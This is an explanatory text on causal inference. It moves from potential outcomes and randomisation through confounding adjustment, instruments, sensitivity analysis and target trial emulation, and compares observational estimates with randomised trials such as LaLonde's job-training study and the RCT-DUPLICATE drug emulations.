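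Random assignment makes treatment statistically independent of the potential outcomes, because a patient's two potential outcomes are fixed before the draw and the draw doesn't depend on them. So E[Y(0) | treated] and E[Y(0) | untreated] both equal E[Y(0)], and selection bias disappears. For the same reason, E[Y(1) | treated] equals E[Y(1)], so the effect on the treated equals the average effect. The researcher doesn't need to know or measure what makes some patients sicker than others.

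But these equalities hold on average over all the draws, and a researcher carries out only one. With six patients, the 20 draws give differences ranging from −8 to +4 days:

| Result of the trial | Number of draws |
|---|---|
| Treated patients are ill for longer | 5 |
| No difference | 1 |
| Treated patients are ill for less time | 14 |

Only two of the draws give exactly −2. Another assigns the drug to the three sickest patients, as the doctor did, and is as misleading as the original data. A researcher who gets that draw has done nothing wrong and may have no way to tell that the result is misleading.

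This problem is smaller in larger trials. The standard deviation of the result over the 20 draws is 2.9 days. With 600 patients, 100 like each of the six, it would be about 0.27 days, and a lottery would almost never make the drug look harmful.

Using what we know beforehand also helps. If the doctor can tell roughly how ill each patient is, we can pair similar patients (1 with 2, 3 with 5, and 4 with 6) and toss a coin within each pair. The result then always lies between −4 and 0. Fisher's method of randomised blocks, which Neyman greatly admired, uses the same idea with plots of land.

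We can't calculate the exact size of the chance error from the data. Neyman found that it depends partly on the correlation between a plot's potential yields, meaning whether the plots that suit one variety also suit another. We can't observe this correlation because each plot grows only one variety. Neyman advised assuming that it is perfect, which may overstate the error but won't usually make a chance difference look real. The assumption is true for the six patients, because the drug shortens every illness by two days.

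When a lottery would be unethical or impossible, researchers need other grounds for thinking that the selection bias is zero, or for correcting it.

### What the notation takes for granted

Writing "Y(1) = 8" for patient 1 already assumes a good deal, and random assignment doesn't make those assumptions true.

One of them is consistency, the rule that a unit's observed outcome equals its potential outcome under the treatment it received. Without it, we couldn't take the 8 days that patient 1 was ill as the value of Y(1). Lin (2024), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals and the Epistemology of Causal Inference*, notes that philosophers call this rule "centering". It holds automatically in Lewis's theory.

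Lin compares potential outcomes to cards that nature deals to each person face down. One card shows whether the person would recover with the treatment and another whether they would recover without it, and only the card for what they actually do is turned over. The comparison assumes that the unturned card also shows an outcome. If recovery is partly a matter of chance, there may be no fact about whether an untreated patient would have recovered with the drug. The notation follows Stalnaker here, whereas Lewis allowed "would recover" and "would not recover" both to be false.

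Even if consistency is a point of logic, it can fail, because researchers usually want Y(1) to be the outcome if somebody gave people the treatment, and the people in their data may have chosen it. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of starting to breastfeed. Some mothers who start continue for at least three months and others stop sooner, and some also use formula. Mothers persuaded to start by a programme might breastfeed for a different length of time or in a different way from those who start by choice. A baby whose mother chose to start may therefore not weigh what it would have weighed if the programme had persuaded her.

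Rubin called two further requirements the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA. One is that each treatment has a single version, or that the version doesn't affect the outcome. Imbens and Rubin imagine a supply of aspirin in which some tablets are old and weak. A patient has one outcome with a strong tablet and another with a weak one, so "Y(aspirin)" isn't a single number. Researchers can treat the two strengths as separate treatments, define the treatment as taking a tablet at random from the supply, or record a cruder outcome, such as survival, which the tablet's strength is less likely to change.

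This requirement overlaps with consistency, and some epidemiologists use one name for both. It is hardest to meet when the "treatment" is a condition people can reach in many ways. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in a review also called *Causal Inference*, give obesity as the classic example of an ill-defined treatment in studies of what causes heart disease. Statisticians disagree about whether such a condition should count as a treatment.

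SUTVA also assumes that one unit's treatment doesn't affect another unit's outcome. Farmers have long known that fertiliser can seep from one plot into the next, so they leave unfertilised "guard rows" between them. People are harder to separate. In some early trials of AIDS drugs, patients shared their pills so that nobody would be left with only a placebo.

Vaccination breaks the assumption even when everyone follows the rules. In 1985, researchers in Matlab, a rural area of Bangladesh, randomly assigned people to one of two oral cholera vaccines or a placebo. *Herd protection of unvaccinated adults by oral cholera vaccines in rural Bangladesh* reports that 89,596 people received at least one dose. *Assessment of Vaccine Herd Protection* describes a later analysis that compared cholera rates among people who took the placebo, according to vaccine coverage where they lived. The rate was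 7 in 1,000 in the fifth of the area with the lowest coverage and 1.5 in 1,000 in the fifth with the highest.

Coverage varied partly by chance and partly because people in some places were more willing to take part, so some of that gap could reflect other differences between neighbourhoods. But we would also expect a gap if vaccinated people pass on less cholera. If so, a villager has no single Y(0), because her risk without the vaccine depends on whether her neighbours were vaccinated. Comparing vaccinated people with unvaccinated people who live near them also understates the value of vaccinating everyone, because it leaves out the protection that both groups get from vaccinated neighbours.

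We can still write down potential outcomes in such cases, but there are many more. If the six patients could infect one another, each would have an outcome for every way of distributing the drug among the six, or 2⁶ = 64 outcomes instead of 2. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* makes this manageable for vaccines by assuming that people mix within their own group but not with other groups. Researchers can then treat each village as a unit and randomise whole villages, though 20 villages of 500 people give only 20 units to compare.

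## When can data without an experiment answer the question?

Researchers cannot assign rainfall at random and would not assign people to smoke for thirty years. In such cases they have only records of what happened.

A causal quantity is identified if, under stated assumptions, we could calculate it from the probabilities of things we can observe. Identification doesn't depend on how much data we have. A thousand years of the gardener's notes would tell us almost exactly how often the ground is wet without rain, but not how likely the ground would be to stay dry on a given day if someone prevented rain, because that depends on what controls the sprinkler. If we assume that the sprinkler's timer runs independently of the weather, that probability is identified, because the rainless days then show what the rainy days would have been like without rain.

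Assumptions narrow the answer by degrees. For the effect of rain on whether the ground is wet, the notes give Y(1) on the 30 rainy days and Y(0) on the other 70. We can fill in the missing values first in the way that makes the effect smallest, and then in the way that makes it largest:

| What we assume | Average effect of rain on wet ground |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the notes | Between −0.28 and 0.72 |
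| Rain always wets the ground | Between 0.42 and 0.72 |
| The timer also ignores the weather | 0.6 |

Limits like those in the first row are often named after the economist Charles Manski. For a yes-or-no outcome, they are always 1 apart and the range between them always includes zero, so without assumptions we can't tell whether a treatment helps or harms. Bareinboim and colleagues quote the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's slogan for this, "no causes-in, no causes-out". Every method below replaces the missing counterfactuals with an assumption, which the data can't fully test because nobody observes those counterfactuals.

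### Kidney stones

Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy*, compared ways of removing kidney stones. They counted a treatment as successful if, after three months, the stones had gone or were smaller than 2 millimetres. Treatment A, open surgery, succeeded in 273 of 350 patients. Treatment B, which needs only a small puncture, succeeded in 289 of 350. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) splits the figures by the size of the stones:

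| | A (open surgery) | B (puncture) |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery did better than the other treatment for both small and large kidney stones, but worse overall. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It happened because 77% of patients with large stones had open surgery, compared with 24% of those with small stones, and large stones are harder to treat by either method.

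To correct for this, we ask how each treatment would have done if all 700 patients had received it. Small stones made up 357 of the 700 cases (51%) and large stones 343 (49%), so we average each treatment's two success rates using those weights:

- A: 0.51 × 93% + 0.49 × 73% ≈ 83%
- B: 0.51 × 87% + 0.49 × 69% ≈ 78%

The ranking of the two treatments has reversed. In terms of the earlier decomposition, surgery raised the success rate of the patients who had it by about 5 percentage points, but selection bias lowered the observed difference by about 9 points.

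The adjusted difference of 5 points is about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. The example shows how much adjustment can matter, but it is weak evidence that open surgery works better.

### Why the calculation works

The averaging gives the mean of Y(1), the outcome under surgery, in three steps:

1. The mean of Y(1) over all patients is the average of its means for small and large stones, weighted by how common each size is. This is arithmetic.
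2. Among patients with stones of the same size, we assume that the choice of treatment is independent of the potential outcomes. The patients who had surgery then have the same mean Y(1) as everyone else with stones of that size.
3. By consistency, the outcomes we observe in the patients who had surgery are their values of Y(1).

If L stands for the variables we adjust for (here, stone size) and T for the treatment, the result is the adjustment formula:

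E[Y(1)] = Σ P(L = l) × E[Y | T = 1, L = l]

The sum runs over all values of L. Everything on the right is observable. The formula for Y(0) is the same with T = 0, and subtracting it from the formula for Y(1) gives the average treatment effect.

The assumption in step 2, called conditional ignorability, is that treatment was effectively assigned at random among patients with stones of the same size. We can't check this because we don't know how the surgery patients would have done with a puncture. Suppose surgeons also avoided operating on frail patients. Then the surgery patients were healthier than others with stones of the same size, and 83% is too high, but the table wouldn't show this.

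The formula also needs both treated and untreated units at every value of L, a condition called positivity. The gardener's notes don't meet this condition if we adjust for rain to find the effect of umbrellas. They include no rainy days without umbrellas and no dry days with them, so half the terms in the formula are undefined.

### The back-door criterion

It is hard to judge directly whether a treatment is independent of potential outcomes given a list of variables. Judea Pearl's back-door criterion lets us work it out from a causal graph, by looking at the paths that connect the treatment to the outcome. A path can follow arrows in either direction. It is a back-door path if it starts with an arrow pointing into the treatment, as in:

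umbrellas ← rain → wet ground

Adjusting for rain blocks this path. In general, we block a path by adjusting for a variable on it that passes an influence along (→ M →) or is a common cause (← M →). A variable where two arrows meet (→ M ←) is called a collider. It already blocks the path, and adjusting for it or any of its effects can open the path.

A set of variables satisfies the back-door criterion if it blocks every back-door path and contains nothing that the treatment affects. If the graph is right, the adjustment formula then gives the effect of the treatment. In the kidney stone example, adjusting for stone size is enough if the only back-door path is treatment ← stone size → success. If frailty also affects both the treatment and its success, there is a second path, and we have to adjust for frailty too.

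The two assumptions mean the same thing in the kidney stone example, but the graph makes it easier to argue about. A surgeon who doubts that doctors "might as well have drawn lots" can point to an arrow missing from the graph.

### When adjusting makes things worse

Adjusting for everything we have measured can bias the answer. Suppose 200 of 400 patients take a useless drug, for reasons unrelated to their illness, and half of each group recovers. The drug gives half its users a rash. Patients come back to the clinic if they have a rash or are still ill.

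| Patients who recovered | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Came back | 50 of 150 (33%) | 0 of 100 (0%) |
| Did not come back | 50 of 50 (100%) | 100 of 100 (100%) |
| All patients | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |

The bottom row correctly shows that the drug does nothing. But if we adjust for coming back, the formula gives a recovery rate of 58% with the drug and 38% without it. People who came back without taking the drug must still be ill, while people who took it may have come back only because of a rash. Coming back is an effect of both the drug and the illness, so adjusting for it misleads us, just as making notes only on days when the ground is wet does.

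For the kidney stones, the right answer came from the rows for each size, and here it comes from the totals. We can't tell from the numbers which to use. We have to know that the stones were large or small before anyone chose a treatment, and that the patients came back to the clinic afterwards.

Adjusting only for things that happened before the treatment avoids this mistake, but a collider can also occur before the treatment. Suppose anxious people tend to visit their doctor and tend to ask for the drug, while people with a hidden illness also tend to visit their doctor and are less likely to recover. If anxiety doesn't affect recovery and the hidden illness doesn't affect who takes the drug, comparing users with non-users gives the right answer. Adjusting for past visits biases the comparison, because among frequent visitors, those who aren't anxious are more likely to have the hidden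 illness.

Sometimes whether to adjust depends on the question. *A First Course in Causal Inference* also gives admissions figures for the six largest departments of Berkeley's graduate school, from a study published in 1975. Together they admitted 45% of the men who applied and 30% of the women. Within departments the gaps were mostly small, and one department admitted 82% of women and 62% of men. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. The reversal resembles the one for kidney stones, but department isn't a confounder here, because applying to a department doesn't affect anyone's gender. If gender influences where people apply, adjusting for department removes the part of gender's effect on admission that comes through that choice. That makes sense if we want to know whether departments treated men and women differently, but not if we want to know why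 a smaller share of women got in.

If we haven't measured the variables that the back-door criterion requires, we may still be able to use the graph to find the effect in another way. Pearl's do-calculus has three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(x). We apply them until only observable probabilities remain. Wang, Richardson and Robins explain in *Causal Inference* that if the effect of an intervention is identifiable from the graph alone, repeated use of these rules will find a formula for it.

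### A lottery for military service

When a graph alone isn't enough to answer a causal question, adding another assumption sometimes makes it possible. Men who join the army may have poorer prospects in civilian life than men who don't, so comparing what veterans and other men later earn could make military service look worse for earnings than it is. Records rarely include everything that affects a man's prospects, so adjusting for what they do include may not solve the problem.

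Angrist (1990), in *Lifetime Earnings and the Vietnam Era Draft Lottery*, used the draft lottery to estimate how military service affected earnings. From 1970, the US government assigned random numbers to dates of birth in a televised drawing, then drafted young men in order of their numbers until it had enough. Among men born in 1950, for example, only those with numbers up to 195 were eligible for the draft. Eligibility didn't fully determine who served, because some eligible men failed the medical and some ineligible men volunteered. But it made some men more likely to serve than others, for reasons unrelated to their prospects. Economists call a variable like draft eligibility an instrument.

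To see what the lottery can tell us, we can sort men by what they would have done in each case, as Lin does for patients who are offered a treatment:

| Type | Serves if eligible? | Serves if not eligible? | Effect of eligibility on earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complier | Yes | No | The effect of serving |
| Always-taker | Yes | Yes | None |
| Never-taker | No | No | None |
| Defier | No | Yes | The effect of serving, with the sign reversed |

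The last column assumes that eligibility affects earnings only by changing whether a man serves. This is called the exclusion restriction. Because the lottery was random, each type is equally common among eligible and ineligible men, apart from chance. If c is the share of compliers and d the share of defiers, then:

- difference in average earnings = c × (average effect on compliers) − d × (average effect on defiers)
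- difference in the share who served = c − d

A defier would volunteer if he were not eligible for the draft but avoid serving if he were. Lin thinks it reasonable to assume that there were none. Then d is 0, and dividing the first line by the second gives the average effect on compliers, which is called the local average treatment effect:

local average treatment effect = (E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (P(T = 1 | Z = 1) − P(T = 1 | Z = 0))

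Here Z is the instrument (eligibility), T is the treatment (serving) and Y is the outcome (earnings). The left side depends on what men would have done and earned in situations that never arose, but everything on the right is observable.

Among white men born in 1950, about 35% of those eligible served, compared with 19% of the others. So 19% were always-takers, 16% were compliers and 65% were never-takers. In 1984, the eligible men earned on average $639 less than the ineligible men. Only the compliers can account for this difference, so we divide $639 by their share, 0.159, which gives an average loss of about $4,000 per complier.

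Angrist estimated, across the cohorts and years he studied, that white veterans lost about $3,500 a year in the early 1980s, or 15% of their earnings. Few of the estimates for a single cohort and year were statistically significant, but the combined estimate was more than three times its standard error. He found no significant loss for nonwhite veterans, but this is weak evidence that they lost nothing. Eligibility changed their chance of serving much less, and dividing by that small change magnifies chance errors.

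Angrist could check part of the argument. Before the lottery, the eligible and ineligible men had earned about the same, as we would expect if the numbers were random. The exclusion restriction is harder to check. Some men stayed at college to avoid the draft, and if a low number made this more likely, eligibility could have affected earnings through education too. Angrist argued that his estimate would then understate the loss from serving, since education tends to raise earnings. He tested for this effect and found no sign of it, though he noted that such tests may not be very sensitive.

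The estimate also applies only to compliers. More than half of the eligible white men born in 1950 who served were always-takers, and we can't learn from the lottery how service affected them. A volunteer who wanted a military career may have lost less than a man who served only because of his number. We can't list the compliers, since an eligible man who served could be a complier or an always-taker. Wang, Richardson and Robins note that an instrument alone doesn't identify the average effect on everyone, though it can if we also assume the effect is similar enough across people.

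Angrist suggested that veterans earned less because they had missed about two years of civilian work experience. His model implied that the loss would disappear at around age 50, with a wide margin of error. In *Long-term Consequences of Vietnam-era Conscription*, Angrist and Chen later used the same lottery with data from the 2000 census, when men born in 1950 were turning 50, and found that the loss was close to zero.

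### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

For smoking and lung cancer, researchers in the 1950s had neither a lottery nor a full list of confounders. They had a strong association, and Ronald Fisher, who had made the case for random allocation in farming trials, didn't think it was enough. In letters reprinted in a pamphlet, Fisher (1959), in *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy*, suggested that smoking and lung cancer might both be "influenced by a common cause, in this case the individual genotype". (He also suggested that the early stages of cancer might lead people to smoke.)

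Fisher had some evidence that genes affect smoking. In a German study of male twins, 24% of identical pairs had distinctly different smoking habits, compared with about half of fraternal pairs. A critic replied that identical twins might copy each other. Fisher then obtained British data on 53 identical pairs, mostly women. About half of the pairs had been separated at or soon after birth, and they were as alike in their smoking as the others. But these data don't cover lung cancer. For Fisher's explanation to work, the genes that lead people to smoke must also cause the disease, and strongly enough to produce the whole association between smoking and lung cancer.

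In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues worked out how strong that would have to be. Smokers were about nine times as likely as nonsmokers to get lung cancer. Suppose smoking is harmless and a gene multiplies the risk by k. If a share p₁ of smokers and a share p₀ of nonsmokers carry the gene, the ratio of their risks is:

r = (1 + (k − 1) × p₁) / (1 + (k − 1) × p₀)

For example, if the gene multiplies the risk by 10, and half of smokers but only a tenth of nonsmokers have it, then r is 5.5/1.9, or about 2.9, well short of 9. The ratio r can't exceed either k or p₁/p₀, so to explain the association, the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers and raise the risk of lung cancer at least ninefold. For heavy smokers, whose risk was about 60 times that of nonsmokers, both figures would have to be at least 60.

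Leppälä (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios*, writes that this calculation "dealt a deathblow" to Fisher's hypothesis. It replaces a vague objection, which anyone can raise against any association, with a specific claim that someone would have to defend. Nobody had found a gene remotely like the one required, though the calculation doesn't prove that none exists. It also doesn't address Fisher's other suggestion, that cancer leads to smoking, but most smokers start decades before they fall ill.

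This kind of calculation is now called sensitivity analysis. Peng Ding and Tyler VanderWeele sharpened Cornfield's result by considering both requirements together. If the hidden factor's association with the treatment is a, and its association with the outcome is b, both measured as risk ratios, then the factor can't produce an association larger than:

ab / (a + b − 1)

If the two are equally strong, each has to be at least r + √(r(r − 1)), a value called the E-value. For a ratio of 9, the E-value is about 17.5, so a gene that only just met both of Cornfield's conditions would not be enough to explain the ratio.

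Some researchers still use a looser condition. *The impossible confounder*, an analysis of how well COVID-19 vaccines work, requires only that a × b be at least as large as the observed ratio. The condition is correct but rules out much less than it could. Under it, a factor with a ratio of 3 on each side might explain a ninefold association, but by Ding and VanderWeele's formula that factor can explain a ratio of at most 9/5, or 1.8.

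For the kidney stones, the adjusted success rates of 83% and 78% have a ratio of only 1.07, which gives an E-value of about 1.3. A hidden factor that was 1.3 times as common among the surgery patients and made success 1.3 times as likely could account for the whole advantage of open surgery. Good general health might well be such a factor.

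## How well do such answers match experiments?

Researchers can test these methods by taking a question that a randomised trial has already answered, estimating the answer again from data without random assignment, and comparing the two results.

The gardener could do this by putting up an awning on randomly chosen days to keep the rain off the lawn, the sprinkler and any rain sensor. If the timer ignores the weather, the ground should stay dry on 60% of those days. If it stayed dry on 72%, that assumption would be wrong.

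The two results can differ for several reasons. The people who got the treatment may have differed from the others in ways nobody measured. The two studies may have estimated different effects, for example in different patients or over different lengths of treatment. Or the gap may be due to chance, which affects trials too. Of these, only unmeasured confounding means that the adjustment failed.

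### A job-training programme

In the mid-1970s, the National Supported Work programme gave temporary jobs to Americans with very poor employment prospects, including former drug addicts, former offenders, school dropouts and women on welfare. The organisers assigned qualified applicants at random to the programme or to a control group.

LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, tried to reproduce the trial's result without its control group, as an economist who had no control group would have done. He compared the 297 male trainees with 2,493 men from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, and then with 15,992 men from the Current Population Survey. The table gives the estimated effect of the programme on 1978 earnings, with 95% intervals calculated from his standard errors. Roughly, an interval covers the effects compatible with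 the data once we allow for chance.

| What the comparison adjusts for | Trial's control group | Panel Study men | Population Survey men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $886 (−50 to 1,820) | −$15,578 (−17,370 to −13,790) | −$8,870 (−9,970 to −7,770) |
| Age, schooling and race | $798 (−130 to 1,720) | −$8,067 (−10,010 to −6,130) | −$4,416 (−5,510 to −3,320) |
| Everything observed, including 1975 earnings | $662 (−330 to 1,650) | −$1,228 (−2,980 to 530) | −$805 (−1,750 to 140) |

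The men in the surveys were much better off than the trainees before the training. In 1975, the trainees earned about $3,100 on average and the Panel Study men about $19,100. Adjustment removed most of the difference, but the programme still appeared to have lowered earnings, when it had probably raised them.

The trainees are the same men in every column, so the three comparisons are meant to measure nearly the same effect. Chance could explain part of the gaps in the last row, but not those in the row above. The main problem was probably that the surveyed men differed from the trainees in ways the adjustment couldn't correct. Few of them resembled a trainee, so the calculation had to extrapolate from men with steady jobs.

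*Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) describes how Dehejia and Wahba reached a much more hopeful conclusion in 1999. They kept only the men whose 1974 earnings were also known, which left 185 trainees and 260 controls, for whom the trial's estimate was $1,794. They then estimated each man's propensity score, the probability of being a trainee given his observed characteristics, and discarded the survey men unlike any trainee. Their estimates came close to the trial's.

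This success didn't carry over to LaLonde's original sample. Smith and Todd, and later Imbens and Xu, found that modern methods mostly gave negative estimates for it, while the trial's estimate was $886. Even in Dehejia and Wahba's sample, the results depended on which survey was used when Imbens and Xu tried a range of methods. With the Population Survey men, all the estimates were positive and several were close to $1,794, but with the Panel Study men they ranged from $4 to $2,420.

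Imbens and Xu then dropped the people who had no close counterpart in the other group. The estimates using the Panel Study men now agreed better with one another, but they were all negative. The trial's own estimate for the remaining trainees was only $306, because dropping people also changes whose average effect we are estimating. The margins of error were too wide to conclude that the survey estimates were wrong.

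A placebo test, which estimates a treatment's effect on something it can't have affected, was more revealing. The training came after 1975, so it can't have affected earnings that year. In the trial, the estimate was close to zero, but with either group of survey men, every method showed a large loss. The test isn't conclusive, because it has to leave 1975 earnings out of the adjustment, whereas the main analysis includes them. Still, it gives good reason to doubt that the remaining variables were enough to make the groups comparable, even in the Population Survey comparison that had matched the trial.

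### Hormones and heart disease

By the 1990s, several observational studies, including the Nurses' Health Study, suggested that women who took hormones after the menopause had less heart disease. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* cites a 1998 summary of these studies, in which women taking oestrogen with progestin had 0.66 times the risk of other women (95% interval 0.53 to 0.84). In 2002, the Women's Health Initiative, a randomised trial of 16,608 women aged 50 to 79, reported that women assigned to hormones developed heart disease at a rate 29% higher than those assigned to a placebo (hazard ratio 1.29, 95% interval 1.02 to 1.63).

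The two intervals don't overlap, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Confounding is an obvious possible explanation, since women who choose to take hormones may be healthier in other ways. But the two kinds of study also estimated different effects. According to *Point*, an article on whether epidemiologists should follow people only from their first exposure, the risk of a heart attack in the trials rose in the first years of treatment and fell later. The observational studies began with women who were already taking hormones, most of whom had passed the period of higher risk.

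Suppose 1,000 women start taking hormones and 1,000 similar women don't. Among those who don't, 10 have a heart attack each year for five years. Among those who do, 24 have one in the first year, because the hormones bring on attacks in the most vulnerable women, and 8 have one in each of the next four years. Researchers who follow everyone from the start will count 56 heart attacks with hormones and 50 without. If they begin in the second year, they will count 32 and 40, and hormones will seem to protect the heart. Adjusting for differences at the start wouldn't help, because the two groups were alike then.

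Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008), in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, therefore re-analysed the Nurses' Health Study as though it were a trial. They copied the design and analysis of the Women's Health Initiative trial, which kept women in their original group whether or not they continued taking the hormones. Much of the gap between the two studies' results disappeared. The Women's Health Initiative had also followed 53,054 women in an observational study. When researchers accounted for how long those women had been taking hormones at enrolment, the heart disease results were also consistent with the trial's.

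Much of the disagreement therefore seems to have come from differences in the question studied, not from confounding. But Hernán and colleagues published their re-analysis six years after the trial, when they already knew the result they were trying to explain, so it is weaker evidence than a correct prediction would have been.

Researchers now call this approach target trial emulation. They write a protocol for the trial they would like to run, including who could join, what each group would receive and when follow-up would begin, and then apply it to existing records as closely as they can. They still have to adjust for confounders, but the protocol guards against mistakes in timing, such as immortal time bias. This bias arises when researchers count patients as treated from the beginning of a study even though they started treatment later. The treated group's survival time then includes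 the period those patients had to survive in order to start treatment, which biases the comparison in the treatment's favour.

*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swedish study of when patients with kidney disease should start dialysis. When the researchers emulated an earlier trial, starting early made almost no difference to the death rate, as in the trial itself. When they analysed the same records using traditional methods that introduced timing biases, the association reversed.

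### Thirty-two drug trials

LaLonde studied one programme, and hormone therapy is one treatment. The RCT-DUPLICATE project emulated 32 drug trials using US insurance claims. The researchers matched patients on more than 100 characteristics and registered each protocol before they looked at how the drugs related to the outcomes. Wang and Schneeweiss (2023), in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, report how closely the results agreed:

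| Trials | Correlation between trial and database estimates (95% interval) | Database estimate inside the trial's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 0.82 (0.64 to 0.91) | 66% |
| 16 with the closest emulation | 0.93 (0.79 to 0.97) | 88% |
| The other 16 | 0.53 (0.00 to 0.83) | 50% |

The correlation of 0.82 isn't very stable, and ranged from 0.44 to 0.86 when the researchers removed one or two possible outliers. On average, the database estimates were neither higher nor lower than the trials', but individual estimates usually ranged from about a third below the trial's hazard ratio to nearly a half above it. That range is wide, given that many of these drugs change the rate of the outcome by less than 20%.

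Some individual pairs show where the disagreements came from. The figures are hazard ratios:

| Trial | Result of the trial | Database, before adjustment | Database, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER (diabetes) | 0.87 (0.78 to 0.97) | 0.57 | 0.82 (0.76 to 0.87) |
| SAVOR-TIMI (diabetes) | 1.00 (0.89 to 1.12) | 0.65 | 0.81 (0.76 to 0.86) |
| IMPACT (chronic lung disease) | 0.85 (0.80 to 0.90) | 1.22 | 1.13 (1.04 to 1.23) |
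| EINSTEIN PE (blood clots in the lung) | 1.12 (0.75 to 1.68) | 0.73 | 0.67 (0.55 to 0.80) |

In LEADER, adjustment removed most of a large bias. In SAVOR-TIMI it removed only part, probably because of unmeasured confounding. The trial compared a drug with a placebo, but insurance claims don't record placebo use, so the researchers used patients on an older and much cheaper class of drugs as the comparison group. Those patients may have been poorer, and claims data contain little information about income.

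IMPACT probably addressed a different question. Patients in the trial had to stop their regular medicines when they joined, and stopping may have made some of them worse for a while. Doctors don't normally require this, so the records don't contain the same comparison.

Chance may explain why EINSTEIN PE, which studied patients with lung clots, disagreed with the database. A sister trial with a nearly identical design tested the same drug in patients with clots in deep veins, and its hazard ratio was 0.68 (0.44 to 1.04). The database estimates for the two trials were 0.67 and 0.75. If the EINSTEIN PE result was due to chance, the database was closer to the truth, but the drug might also work differently on the two kinds of clot.

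These explanations are plausible, but Wang and Schneeweiss stress that the causes are difficult to separate. Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials*, tried to separate them statistically for 29 of the pairs. They measured disagreement on a scale where 1 is what chance alone would produce. It fell from 1.90 to 1.00 when they allowed for three features of the trials: treatment that began in hospital, where claims don't record it; regular medicines that patients had to stop on joining; and drugs that took a long time to work. If that result is right, confounding explains little of the disagreement. However, they chose these features by comparing 1,024 possible models on only 29 pairs, so some of the fit may be luck. One of the closest emulations also disagreed clearly with its trial, ONTARGET, with a hazard ratio of 0.83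 in the emulation and 1.01 in the trial.

The review by Wang and colleagues, a separate team, covers a wider range of work, with 106 pairs from 49 studies. The correlation was 0.58 (0.43 to 0.69) overall and 0.83 (0.73 to 0.89) among the 62 closest emulations. Closer emulations again agreed better with the trials, but agreement was weaker than in RCT-DUPLICATE. Overall, the emulations' estimates were not consistently higher or lower than the trials', but those based on insurance claims did lean one way, by about 11% on average.

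### Right answers for the wrong reasons

An estimate can match a trial's result even when its assumptions are false, as LaLonde's results for women show. In the trial, the programme raised women's earnings by $851. When LaLonde compared the trainees with women in the Panel Study who had been on welfare, and adjusted for age, schooling and race, his estimate was $870. But the same adjustment showed the trainees earning about $1,500 less than the other women in 1975, before they had any training, so the groups weren't comparable and the estimate was close only because its errors happened to cancel.

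LaLonde then narrowed the comparison to women who had also been out of work in 1976. Their earnings in 1975 were almost the same as the trainees', so the groups passed the check, yet the estimate was $2,915, more than three times the trial's. The women in the trial's control group received no training, but their average earnings still rose from $877 in 1975 to $3,819 in 1979, while the survey women's rose from $937 to only $1,602. The women in the control group had applied for a job programme and had no children under six, so they may well have been readier to work than the women in the survey, a difference that didn't show up in their past earnings.

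The drug trials contain similar cases. One of them, TRITON-TIMI, compared two drugs that prevent blood clots, and the emulation matched it on every measure of agreement. But in the same records, patients on one drug were hospitalised with pneumonia less often (0.83, 0.73 to 0.95), though the researchers hadn't expected either drug to affect pneumonia. That suggests the groups differed in some way besides the drug they took.

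An average effect that matches the trial's can also hide errors that cancel out between people. In Dehejia and Wahba's sample, with the Population Survey men as the comparison group, one of the methods Imbens and Xu tried gave an average effect close to the trial's. When they estimated the effect separately for men with different characteristics, the trial data gave effects between −$236 and $3,817, and the survey data gave effects between −$5,667 and $7,102. Someone using the survey estimates to decide which men to train would have made bad choices, even though the average was about right.

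Agreement is still some evidence for the assumptions, because a false assumption often produces a visible gap between the predicted and experimental results, as an unplugged timer would under the gardener's awning. But some false assumptions produce no gap. Dry ground on 60% of the awning days would fit a timer with a rain sensor as well as one that ignores the weather.

### Which trials get emulated

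The RCT-DUPLICATE researchers chose trials they thought they could copy. The insurance records had to include the treatment, the outcome and the main confounders, the groups had to be well balanced after matching, and there had to be enough patients. These requirements are sensible for testing the method at its best, but they mean we can't infer from the correlation of 0.82 how well an ordinary observational study would do. Also, 21 of the 32 trials compared two active drugs, and patients who get either of two drugs for the same illness are probably more alike than treated and untreated patients.

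The figure of 0.93 for the closest emulations makes the method look even better. The researchers decided what counted as close after the project had begun to produce results, and they describe that analysis as exploratory. Even if their criteria are right, we can check how close an emulation is only when there is a trial to compare it with. A presentation from Duke University (2022) quotes the project's hope that matching known trials would give people confidence in analyses of questions that have no trial. That inference is reasonable for another comparison of two diabetes drugs, but much less so for the effects of smoking or military service.

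Knowing the trial's result could also help researchers match it, even unintentionally, because they may keep looking for mistakes until the numbers agree. Registering a protocol in advance limits this, but only 17 of the 49 studies in the review by Wang and colleagues had a public protocol or registration. Studies with disappointing results may also never have been published. The review cites an earlier analysis by Hemkens and colleagues, in which observational studies published before the corresponding trials overstated the survival benefit of treatment by a factor of 1.31 on average (1.03 to 1.65). Those studies weren't designed as emulations, so we can't tell how much of the improvement since then comes from better design and how much from knowing the result.

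The best protection is to predict a trial's result before it is known. The RCT-DUPLICATE team has done this for two trials that have since finished. For CAROLINA, which compared two diabetes drugs, they estimated a hazard ratio of 0.91 (0.79 to 1.05), and the trial's result was 0.98 (0.84 to 1.14). For PRONOUNCE, which compared two prostate cancer drugs, they estimated 1.35 (0.94 to 1.93), and the result was 1.28 (0.59 to 2.79). The CAROLINA prediction is more impressive, because the PRONOUNCE trial was so imprecise that predictions of no effect or a doubled risk would also have fallen inside its interval.

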